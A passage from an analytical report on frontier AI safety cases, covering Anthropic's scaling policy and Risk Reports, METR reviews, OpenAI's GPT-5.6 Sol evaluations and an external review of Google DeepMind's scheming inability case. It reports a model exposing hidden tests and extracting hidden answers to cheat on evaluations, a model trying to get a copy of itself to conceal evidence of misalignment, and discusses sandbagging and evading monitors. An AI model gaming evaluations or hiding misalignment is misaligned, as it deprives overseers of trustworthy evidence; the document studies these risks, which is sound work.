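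The threat model also determined how much security the claim needed. In the month it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who steals the weights. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from weapons advice came from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. Someone more worried about a single well-funded group would not accept that reasoning.

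Anthropic still used the inability argument after Opus 4 because it had a higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, called CBRN-4. For later releases, it had to argue both that its safeguards were good enough for the abilities the model might already have and that the model still lacked the more dangerous ones.

### Tests that Claude Opus 4.6 had outgrown

By February 2026, the second argument had also become hard to sustain because tests were becoming saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the results to distinguish between them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the extent of saturation in the three areas the company was tracking.

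| Area | Test results | What Anthropic relied on instead |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | The model roughly reached the scores Anthropic had set for a simple rule-out | Staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees |
| Chemical and biological weapons | The model beat its predecessors across a set of biology tasks | A trial with experts, in which the model's help still led to critical errors and unworkable protocols |
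| Cyberattacks | About 100% on the Cybench tasks and 66% on CyberGym | There was no formal threshold to rule out; Anthropic planned harder tests and more monitoring |

Anthropic's threshold for AI research, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Like the replication tests of 2023, Anthropic's tests were much easier than the real job. Opus 4.6's high scores therefore did not prove that it could do the job, but Anthropic could no longer use the tests as evidence that it couldn't.

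Anthropic used this gap to defend its decision. It argued that a real researcher needs broad, coherent problem-solving over long periods and the ability to work with other people, and that Opus 4.6 lacked these skills. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult".

Some of the evidence Anthropic published was, in safety case terms, a defeater for its own side-claim about elicitation. On one automated research test, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. Some survey respondents also thought that sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tools would already bring the model up to the threshold.

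Other parts of its elicitation were careful. Evaluators tested several versions of the model from different points in training, including some without safety training, and counted the best score any version achieved.

In biology, Anthropic relied mainly on the human trial. Experts using Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than those using the previous model, Opus 4.5. Even so, Anthropic called the rule-out less clear than it would like. The company had a limited understanding of who the attackers would be and which abilities they would need, partly because it lacked access to restricted information. Goemans and colleagues had named the same problem as a defeater in their cyber template.

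The Cybench score counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 30 attempts. A model with a 10% chance per attempt would solve a task in 30 tries about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30), so even an unreliable model can score near 100%. At that level, the test could no longer measure improvement. In informal testing, Anthropic also saw cyber abilities that it had expected to appear only later.

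Anthropic also disclosed that, under time pressure, its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it and to analyze the results. A model with hidden goals could have used this work to lower its own scores. Anthropic considered the risk small because it had found no sign of such goals and thought its training was unlikely to produce them. That reasoning makes the inability argument depend partly on the model being trustworthy, which such arguments are supposed to avoid.

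As with Opus 4, Anthropic took a precaution rather than rely entirely on a close judgment. Crossing the research threshold would have required it to write an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. It wrote a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. It had already written a practice report on its models from the summer of 2025, in which it found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that their misaligned actions would substantially contribute to a later catastrophe.

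### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic now relied mainly on the survey to judge whether Opus 4.6 met the research threshold. It reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model did, and it cited this result again in a risk report later that month.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey in detail. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements in scaffolding and tools. The most skeptical answer available was that this was unlikely (less than a 50% chance). The result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees had put the chance at 40% or at 1%, but only an estimate of 1% would support a claim that the risk is very low.

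Five of the 16 had at first chosen a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to suspect strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied higher risk and did not ask the other eleven whether they had imagined too hard a threshold, so the corrections could only lower the apparent risk.

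One of the five never answered the question directly. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's introduction mentioned its use in ruling the threshold in or out, and the table with the key question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR doubted that employees could judge such questions accurately even with neutral wording, because its own experiments had shown that software developers are bad at estimating the effect of AI on their work. It was especially skeptical that employees could guess how much a model they had barely used could improve with better elicitation. Like the saturated tests it replaced, the survey needed an assumption about elicitation.

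METR's most important objection was to Anthropic's claim that a model that can't fully automate research poses little risk of this kind. METR argued that progress could still accelerate dramatically if AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. Even a perfect survey about full automation would not have addressed that possibility.

Anthropic's defense of expert judgment is reasonable but limited. The company already used human experts to assess biological risk, and it said it might build longer tasks to replace the saturated ones. It also expected judgments like these to become much more ambiguous. METR recommended improving the surveys with more participants, neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%", and adding other evidence such as trends in algorithmic efficiency.

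METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish it. METR's reasons included its own evaluations and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. The evidence from public use didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so it could not have justified that decision, although it could reassure people afterward.

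### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. Earlier versions had linked each capability threshold to a list of required safeguards, so the main question about a new model was whether it had crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 keeps capability thresholds, but instead of listing future safeguards for each one, it describes what a developer should be able to argue. Anthropic calls a list of controls "overly rigid" and says it would rather focus on "what sort of argument an AI developer should make".

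Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released and some it uses only internally. The report has to describe the threat models, the evidence about each model's abilities and behavior, the safeguards, and the risk that remains after them. It must also judge the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic can release new models between reports if it discusses how they change the analysis.

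This is closer to a safety case than the old yes-or-no decision was. A capability score becomes one part of an argument that also covers who might misuse the model and what would stop them. Developers can still use inability arguments. For the risk that an AI system sabotages its developer's work, Anthropic writes that the case can at first be simple and rely heavily on the system's limited abilities. For the most capable systems, it wants a very high standard of evidence, because those systems might have manipulated much of the evidence.

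But the policy also weakened the consequences of a bad result. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy included a commitment to pause. Version 3.0 presents the strong arguments as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic promises to delay in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that it is ahead and no competitor will soon have a similarly powerful model. Outside those situations, it could acknowledge that a model poses a high risk and release it anyway, on the grounds that other companies' models make the added risk small. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

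Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. First, if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Second, nobody can yet specify which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which protections will be enough. Anthropic admits that under flexible standards, developers may disagree about what a good argument is, and it thinks outside bodies should eventually decide.

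The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The objection is strongest against the first reason, uncertainty about tests. That uncertainty explains why Anthropic would replace a fixed checklist with an argument, but it doesn't explain why the company should be free to proceed when the argument fails. That freedom depends entirely on the claim about competition, and no capability evaluation can support that claim.

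The policy requires outside review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. Its working definition of "highly capable" was the ability to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. It announced in April that version 3.2 gave the trust power to request outside review of a Risk Report.

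### The August 2026 Risk Report

The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has much of the structure of a safety case. It makes eight numbered claims, some with subclaims, and then lists limitations. The first claim is an inability claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Later claims concern the harm from known misalignment, the chance that Anthropic has missed severe misalignment, and the chance that monitoring or other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Claim 7, that "threat modeling is sufficient", would be a side-claim about completeness in the cyber template.

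The limitations resemble open defeaters. Models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, which is a direct objection to the first claim. Their abilities might also change suddenly as they grow, or they might recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

Anthropic expresses its confidence in words, calling unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". It supports this with four subclaims, two of which use the weaker phrase "somewhat unlikely". Their combined strength depends on whether they are independent. For example, if the four leave doubts of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% and are fully independent, the combined doubt is about 0.4%. If a single well-hidden goal could invalidate all four, the combined doubt could be as high as 20%.

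In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk, the risk of a model behaving in ways the company did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic (2026) attributes the change to incidents during cybersecurity testing that had made the company less certain. Evidence from outside the planned evaluations therefore changed the conclusion, which a safety case should allow. Mowshowitz was more critical, writing in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic several times conceded versions of his objections without changing its conclusions.

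### Judgments about the newest Claude models

Anthropic now calls its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones that could be far more destructive. For the models it released in the fall of 2026, Anthropic assumed that they met CB-1, added safeguards, and argued that they fell short of CB-2.

For its smaller models, Anthropic makes the second argument mostly by comparison with a more capable model. It judged that Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach the higher thresholds for weapons or autonomous research. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less capable on most tests and scored 167.93 on Anthropic's combined index, against 169.12 for Opus 5.5, so Anthropic applied the same conclusion to it. This saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that the judgment about Opus 5.5 was right and that a model with a lower overall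 score is not better at the specific capabilities that would make it dangerous.

Results from Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model, raised doubt about the second assumption. Haiku beat two larger models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, on one part of a test of predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic answered this defeater by noting that Haiku struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences and did poorly on long, open-ended research. These are good reasons, but Anthropic had run only automated biology tests on Haiku, not trials with people, because the model was not at the frontier.

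Haiku's results also show how easy it is to misread a low score. In one test of whether a model could carry out a secret harmful task while the monitor could not see its reasoning, Haiku succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. Haiku scored lower partly because it often declined to try, which is not evidence that it could not do the task.

The safety argument for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, could not rely on a conclusion about a stronger model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. The safeguards argument is therefore about filters in Fable's case and about which organizations get access in Mythos's.

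On CB-2, Anthropic relied on an exercise in which participants worked on scenarios about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, while the equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no submission had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model made subtle, pervasive errors of judgment, such as overestimating how new an idea was.

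The evidence for a large time saving is as clear as the evidence for low feasibility. The decision depends on treating feasibility as the limiting factor, which is plausible because a quick route to an unworkable weapon is not very dangerous. But the participants also reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools and not necessarily to the model. If better tools would have raised the feasibility scores, the exercise did not elicit the model's full capabilities.

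Mowshowitz agreed with the CB-2 decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it. Without a score fixed in advance, the company can reach the same conclusion every time, as long as each model is only slightly better than the last. He doubted that this method would detect a sudden jump in capability before it happened.

He rejected Anthropic's other decision, that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for accelerating AI research. A few days earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviews and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Estimates from different analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies'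 models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The doubling resembles the definition in version 3.0 but uses a different baseline. METR compared Anthropic's pace with the company's own earlier pace, while the policy referred to progress from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic had also revised the threshold by August. Still, the estimate makes it hard to defend a claim that the safety margin was comfortable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information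 that could speed up its competitors.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI kept a more explicit system of thresholds. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "high" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability needs them during development as well. Like Anthropic, OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protections.

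Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses the term "safety case". Evaluators run early warning tests that should trigger before a model reaches a critical capability level. If a model reaches one of the critical levels for misuse, the company has to write a safety case for its safeguards, and a governance body has to judge that safety case adequate before general release. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

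The policies differ most in what they require for a model below a capability threshold. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the formal safety case begins roughly when the company can no longer argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, although it has also published an inability case for scheming. Anthropic has to explain the remaining risk in its Risk Reports whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's framework still depends heavily on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the company needs measurements that can support that decision.

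### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task the model completes half the time. As with GPT-5, OpenAI answered questions that outside tests couldn't settle. It also gave METR the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails.

The model cheated too often for this to work. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffolding. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts.

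| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

An invented example shows how the same model behavior can produce such different estimates. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three without cheating, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if the evaluators discard the attempts that involved cheating.

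Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solved tasks in the permitted way, but a model that cheated might also have been able to do the work properly. The estimate of 11.3 hours could therefore be too low, and underestimating capability is the dangerous error in an inability argument. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, though finding an exploit also takes skill. Discarding the attempts avoids scoring them either way, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

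If a developer had set a limit of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, the first two estimates would have been below it and the third above. METR wrote that none of the three figures was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, although it could have reported a comfortable margin under its standard method.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Together these suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks.

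This argument is reasonable, but it differs from one based on a model failing a dangerous capability test. It relies on the claims that the best existing systems are below the threshold, that OpenAI's benchmarks would reveal a large improvement, and that the new model did not depart sharply from the trend. The last claim is the hardest to defend, because detecting an unexpected jump is one of the main reasons to test a new model. The argument also gets weaker as the trend approaches the threshold. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities were rising quickly and had become harder to measure.

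METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had told METR that its monitoring caught incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that the same monitoring would probably catch worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer problems, because that model might have learned to hide them.

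## 2026: outside review and criticism of evaluation-based cases

Google DeepMind's 2025 inability case for scheming gave outsiders a rare chance to examine a full safety argument about a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In April 2026, six reviewers published their assessment, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each had spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Stephen Barrett, first author of the 2025 paper on confidence, led the team. Robin Bloomfield helped design the review, which followed Assurance 2.0.

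The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its top-level claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The published review contains no reply from the company to the findings.

### The argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

A model schemes if it covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind's first premise was that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and how people are using it. The second premise was that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

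Let H mean that the model can cause severe harm, S that it has the stealth, and A that it has the awareness. The argument is then:

1. If H, then S and A.
2. Not S, or not A.
3. Therefore, not H.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to dispute one of them. Google DeepMind supported the first premise by citing earlier research and comparing the model to an employee. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For the second premise, it relied on the model's results on proxy tasks.

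The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for making a clear inability claim, which avoided the harder problem of proving that the model was aligned. They also praised it for being unusually explicit about the structure of its argument, the argument's dependence on test results and some of its defeaters, and for publishing the tests for others to use. They added that the gaps they found reflected the state of the field and were not unique to the company.

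### What the claim covered

The case did not define "severe harm". In another paper, Google DeepMind had written that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers answered that, until society agrees, the developer has to say what scale of harm it means. For their review, they defined severe harm as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

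The reviewers also could not tell whether the claim was about the language model alone or the model together with its scaffolding, memory and tools. They sketched the system that employees would probably use and counted 11 components, including the monitors and the person who approves the output. Google DeepMind had tested only the language model. The other components matter because a model that can't work out its own situation may still get that information from its instructions or stored notes.

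The setting was equally vague. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by Google DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

Google DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months, but did not tie this period to any measurable limit. The case relied partly on the models lacking planning and situational awareness, and the company's engineers would be working to improve both during those months because they make a product more useful.

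It was also unclear whether the case had informed any release decision. Google DeepMind cited it in the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro and reported that the model had not reached an alert threshold, but a later version of the company's safety framework described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers judged the case by the standards of a deployment decision. If Google DeepMind meant it only as research, some of their criticisms are weaker, such as the lack of numerical risk targets, but even a research paper should define the harm it claims to rule out.

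### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The first premise included the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind described its support for this claim as threat modeling and examples. The reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees. They also offered two counterexamples.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, losing the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, someone made a bad change to an important system, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it even though nobody had hidden anything.

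The CrowdStrike incident refutes the claim as written, since one exception is enough to disprove "cannot". Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so it shows how such harm can happen but does not count as severe.

Both incidents were also accidents, while Google DeepMind's reasoning was about sabotage, so they don't show that an ordinary employee could wreck a company on purpose. But they show that a very harmful change can get past the usual checks without any skill at concealment, and a scheming model could exploit the same weakness. This undermines the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth, though it doesn't establish how much stealth it would need.

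The comparison with employees has other problems. AI models can work much faster than people and produce more than anyone can review, and companies have economic reasons to supervise them less. Google DeepMind had pointed this out itself, and had already named ten of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list. It considered its defeaters important but still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable, although Assurance 2.0 requires both.

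### From the test results to deployment

The second premise requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities, which makes it easier to defend than a claim that it lacks both. The reviewers thought a model with only one of the abilities might still cause severe harm, and they recommended that Google DeepMind argue that both were absent. Suppose, for illustration, that someone is 80% confident that the model lacks each ability, and the two judgments are independent. Their confidence would be 96% that it lacks at least one (1 − 0.2²), but only 64% that it lacks both (0.8²).

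The reviewers weighed the test results using the same comparison as Good's measure, but gave their answers in words because they considered any probabilities too subjective. They judged that the results moderately confirmed that the model did not reliably show the two abilities on Google DeepMind's tests, but only weakly confirmed that it would lack those abilities in deployment.

The same score can support the two claims to different degrees. Suppose a model without situational awareness fails the tests 95% of the time, and a model that can do what the tests measure fails 20%. A failure is then 4.75 times as likely from the first model. For the deployment claim, the comparison is with a model that would gain awareness from the memory and tools available in real use. That model might fail 70% of the time when tested without them. The ratio falls to about 1.4, so a failure is weak evidence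 of what the deployed system could do.

The situational awareness tests also overlapped. Nine of the 11 measured essentially the same ability, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. If a model with the ability had a 30% chance of failing each test, it would fail all 11 independent tests about twice in a million tries, but it would fail all three nearly 3% of the time. The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported Google DeepMind's claim and two others were weak evidence against it. The company had called some of its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and had acknowledged the possibility of sandbagging, but had taken no measures against sandbagging.

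The reviewers argued that Google DeepMind had not justified a conclusion as strong as the one it stated. They did not say that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and their criticism does not imply that it was.

The reviewers had noticed many of the problems on first reading. With closer contact, they wrote, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before continuing. Their review took three months, and the case was meant to last four. A developer that waited for one such review would have little time left to rely on the result.

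### Safety engineers and the limits of testing

The reviewers' broadest objection was that a case built entirely on capability tests can fail even if every score is accurate, because it lacks evidence about how the company built the model and how it manages safety. Companies in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices have to provide this evidence as well as test results. An AI company might update the model after the tests, or the testing software might be faulty. Managers might relax oversight under commercial pressure, and staff might lack the skills to recognize a problem or the freedom to report it.

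In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues at the University of York made a similar objection to most research on safety cases for frontier AI. They thought AI researchers had borrowed the safety case from other industries but left out much of the method. Engineers traditionally start a safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system is retired, whereas AI researchers often start with a finished model and check whether tests reveal a problem.

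For biological weapons, a case covering a model's whole life might start with what the developer removed from the training data. It would then address later training, safeguards at release and monitoring afterward, and record the risk remaining after each step. Ibrahim Habli, one of the York researchers, had already worked on a broader argument, described as "Balanced, Integrated and Grounded" in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025).

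Feakins and colleagues also question the usual reason for using safety cases in AI, that safety cases have worked in other industries. They argue that this record is no reason to expect success if AI researchers don't adopt the techniques those industries rely on. One of their examples is the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, which attaches evidence directly to the claim about novel attacks, without the argument needed to explain why monitoring and an emergency procedure are enough.

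The critics describe the capability evaluation methods as rigorous and think these could be an important part of a fuller assessment. They also compare published evaluations and system cards to a hazard log, the record in which engineers track each danger and what they have done about it.

AI developers can reply that the traditional methods don't transfer easily, and Feakins and colleagues partly agree. They expect mathematical proofs of correctness to be difficult for large neural networks, and they note that frontier AI lacks the established standards that engineers in other fields use to derive safety requirements. Evidence about process also can't replace capability tests, because AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it.

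Existential risk is another difficulty. Engineers usually measure risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity, but Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of human extinction could seem infinite. They suggest the British principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may stop reducing a risk once the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate, so the company would first have to decide how to value the harm.

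### Arguing for a conclusion

Another objection is that writing a safety case makes people less objective. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* collects the views of several AI safety researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the password-locked models, said that writing such a case would have "bad epistemic effects" because it puts researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe.

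By contrast, Joshua Clymer, the 2024 framework's first author, reported that thinking about safety cases had improved his understanding of the risks, for example by making him consider failures too rare to appear in tests. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one conversation in a million. A developer that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while 100 million conversations with users would include about 100 dangerous ones.

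Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt's criticism fits what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to rubber-stamp a decision. For a proper case, they argue, a company collects evidence about risk throughout development. They respond similarly to Bowen and colleagues, who had objected that a developer can stop testing once it has one compelling case. The British military, whose standards Bowen and colleagues cited, keeps reassessing its equipment until retirement.

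A company that writes a safety case for its own system profits from a favorable conclusion. To counter that bias, the six reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They also recommended that a safety case list the company as its author, not individual employees, because criticism is easier to give and receive when it isn't personal.

The Google DeepMind case offers some support to both sides. The company listed ten reasons to doubt its own conclusion, which readers would not have learned from a table of test scores, but it then kept the conclusion without resolving those doubts.

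### Whether a failed case would stop a company

According to *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, Greenblatt thinks companies probably couldn't make strong safety cases for very powerful AI if it arrives within four years. They would need security that could withstand the most capable governments, and they would have to reduce the risk of scheming sufficiently. He also thinks a company that couldn't make such a case would be unlikely to slow down voluntarily, even though a safety case is supposed to prevent deployment if its argument fails.

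If Greenblatt is right, some evaluations are much less useful than they seem, because a company would cite a reassuring result in its safety case but would not change what it did after an alarming one. He therefore prefers research that could produce clear evidence of danger. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, similarly thinks his colleagues focus too much on scenarios with enough political will for costly precautions.

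Clymer agreed with part of this. For the near term, he preferred risk reports, in which companies describe the risks they observe and don't have to convince everyone that their systems are safe. Safety cases take more work and would restrict development more, so they are less likely to win political support. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic could already give high assurance that their models wouldn't be misused for chemical and biological weapons, partly because Anthropic's safeguards had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. He did not expect companies to be able to give similar assurance against extinction-level threats from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years.

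Anthropic's 2026 policy is some evidence for Greenblatt's prediction, since the company adopted Risk Reports and said it could not commit to following the strictest recommendations on its own. Even so, a failed argument can be useful if the company publishes it, because employees and governments can then see what the company could not show. An anonymous expert quoted in the same article instead argued that because commercial pressure makes developers want to release systems that may be unsafe, they should have to explain why they think those systems are safe enough. This supports making safety cases compulsory, which would require regulators with the expertise to review them.

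### Testing the decision-maker's understanding

A good safety case is of limited use if the person who approves a release doesn't understand it. In the past, a good case was evidence that its writers understood the system. AI tools can now produce documents that look coherent even if nobody has thought them through, and companies are under pressure to release models quickly. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and four others proposed a remedy in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*.

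Under the proposal, the decision-maker writes a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case about their own knowledge. Its top-level claim is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D", with the supporting analysis named. The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the reasons for considering that decision over an alternative. The decision-maker must be able to explain each of these, reason through it, predict the effect of changes, challenge it, and say how it might need revising.

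In the 40-task example, an executive might explain the scores correctly. Testing prediction could mean asking the executive how better scaffolding would affect the seven-task margin. An executive who didn't know that the score depends on scaffolding probably couldn't answer, and would have approved the release without realizing how fragile the evidence was.

No executive can master every detail, so the proposal lets executives defer to experts if they say where they do so and why that trust is justified. They must also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. Other suggested tests ask executives to defend the safety case without AI assistance and to find the flaw in a plausible argument written by an AI system.

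A team of four tried the method for 12 weeks on a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The team first tried to build on Google DeepMind's safety case, much as a carmaker might rely on safety documents from the company that supplies its brakes.

This did not work, partly because Google DeepMind's argument assumed the oversight that exists inside Google, which customers don't receive with the model. The proposal therefore says that the supposed inability case "was in fact a control case". The scale of harm was also too large for a customer such as RobotCorp, which wanted to keep losses below $10 million, one-hundredth of the $1 billion that the April reviewers had assumed. The unresolved defeaters were another obstacle. The proposal recommends that AI developers supply safety cases their customers can use,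 stating the conditions under which each claim holds.

The team then changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep investing in controls and evidence that might justify deployment later. The team considered this a success for the method because trying to understand the argument had shown that nobody could yet make the original decision responsibly. It also criticized its own new case, which included a risk target of one in 10,000 that the team had not derived from anything.

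The trial did not show that the method can identify a decision-maker who lacks understanding, because the team devised tests but nobody took them. Team members who drafted statements did find gaps in their own understanding, even though they had helped build the case. In a large company, the chief executive might defer to the chief technology officer, who defers to the head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. The proposal leaves open what would justify trust in such a chain.
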